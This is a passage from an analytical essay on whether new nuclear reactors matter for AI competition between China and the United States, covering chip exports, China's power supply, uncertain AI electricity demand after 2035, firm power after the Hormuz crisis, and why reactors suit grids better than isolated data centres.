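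An American decision on chip exports could affect China's position in AI by 2030 far more than a Chinese decision to approve another ten reactors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. With servers and cooling, those chips would need about 5 GW, which is about as much as China adds to its electricity supply in a month.

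After 2030 the argument becomes more uncertain. A commenter discussing *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* on the forum LessWrong gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in computing power and AI, because China might by then have learned to make the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American companies would be facing worse power shortages. Both developments are plausible, and together they would make electricity matter much more to the contest than it does today.

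Reactors are a small part of China's advantage in power supply. Even if China stopped approving new ones, those already under construction would keep opening into the early 2030s, and solar, wind and coal would still give it far more spare power than the United States. The United States also has several ways to get more power, and building new reactors is the slowest.

Chinese state media have nevertheless begun to connect new reactors with AI. When Changjiang 3 entered commercial operation, the Global Times ran a headline saying that it "can support China's computing power" (Sun (2026), in *Hualong One nuclear power unit goes commercial in Hainan*). The headline is better evidence of how officials now like to present reactors than of why they approved this one.

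### Demand after 2035

The best argument for ordering reactors now is that AI will still need electricity after 2035. New data centres will open every year, and an AP1000 that starts up in 2036 could serve several generations of them. A government that waits for proof of demand before ordering will then have to wait another nine years for its first reactor.

AI's electricity demand by then is very hard to predict. The IEA reports that the energy used for each AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year. But newer uses, such as making videos or running agents that work through long tasks, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. So far, growth in use has outweighed the efficiency gains, but a small error in forecasting either trend would compound into a huge difference over a decade. If the most important advances in AI come in the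 next five years, as some researchers expect, no reactor ordered today can be ready in time to affect them.

Unlike solar farms, reactors also provide firm power, which is electricity available at any hour and in any weather. Fuel is a small part of their costs, and owners can store years of it. That has looked more attractive since the Hormuz crisis, which the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. Evans reports that many countries have responded by emphasising domestic energy sources more. American gas producers are less exposed than Asian importers, but a data centre that burns gas for 20 years still risks a rise in the price of gas.

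A data centre powered by a single reactor would still need a second source of power, because the reactor has to shut down for a few weeks every 18 months or so to refuel. It would also need batteries, because AI data centres can change their demand by more than half of their capacity within a second, according to the IEA, and no reactor can adjust its output that fast. Most reactors will therefore be more useful to AI as part of a grid than as private power plants.

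Supplying a grid also makes the investment safer. An AP1000 should run for at least 60 years, much longer than anyone can forecast demand for AI. If data centres need less electricity than expected, the reactor's owner can sell the power to households and factories, or use the reactor to replace an ageing plant. A small reactor on a remote AI campus with no grid connection can sell power only to that campus.
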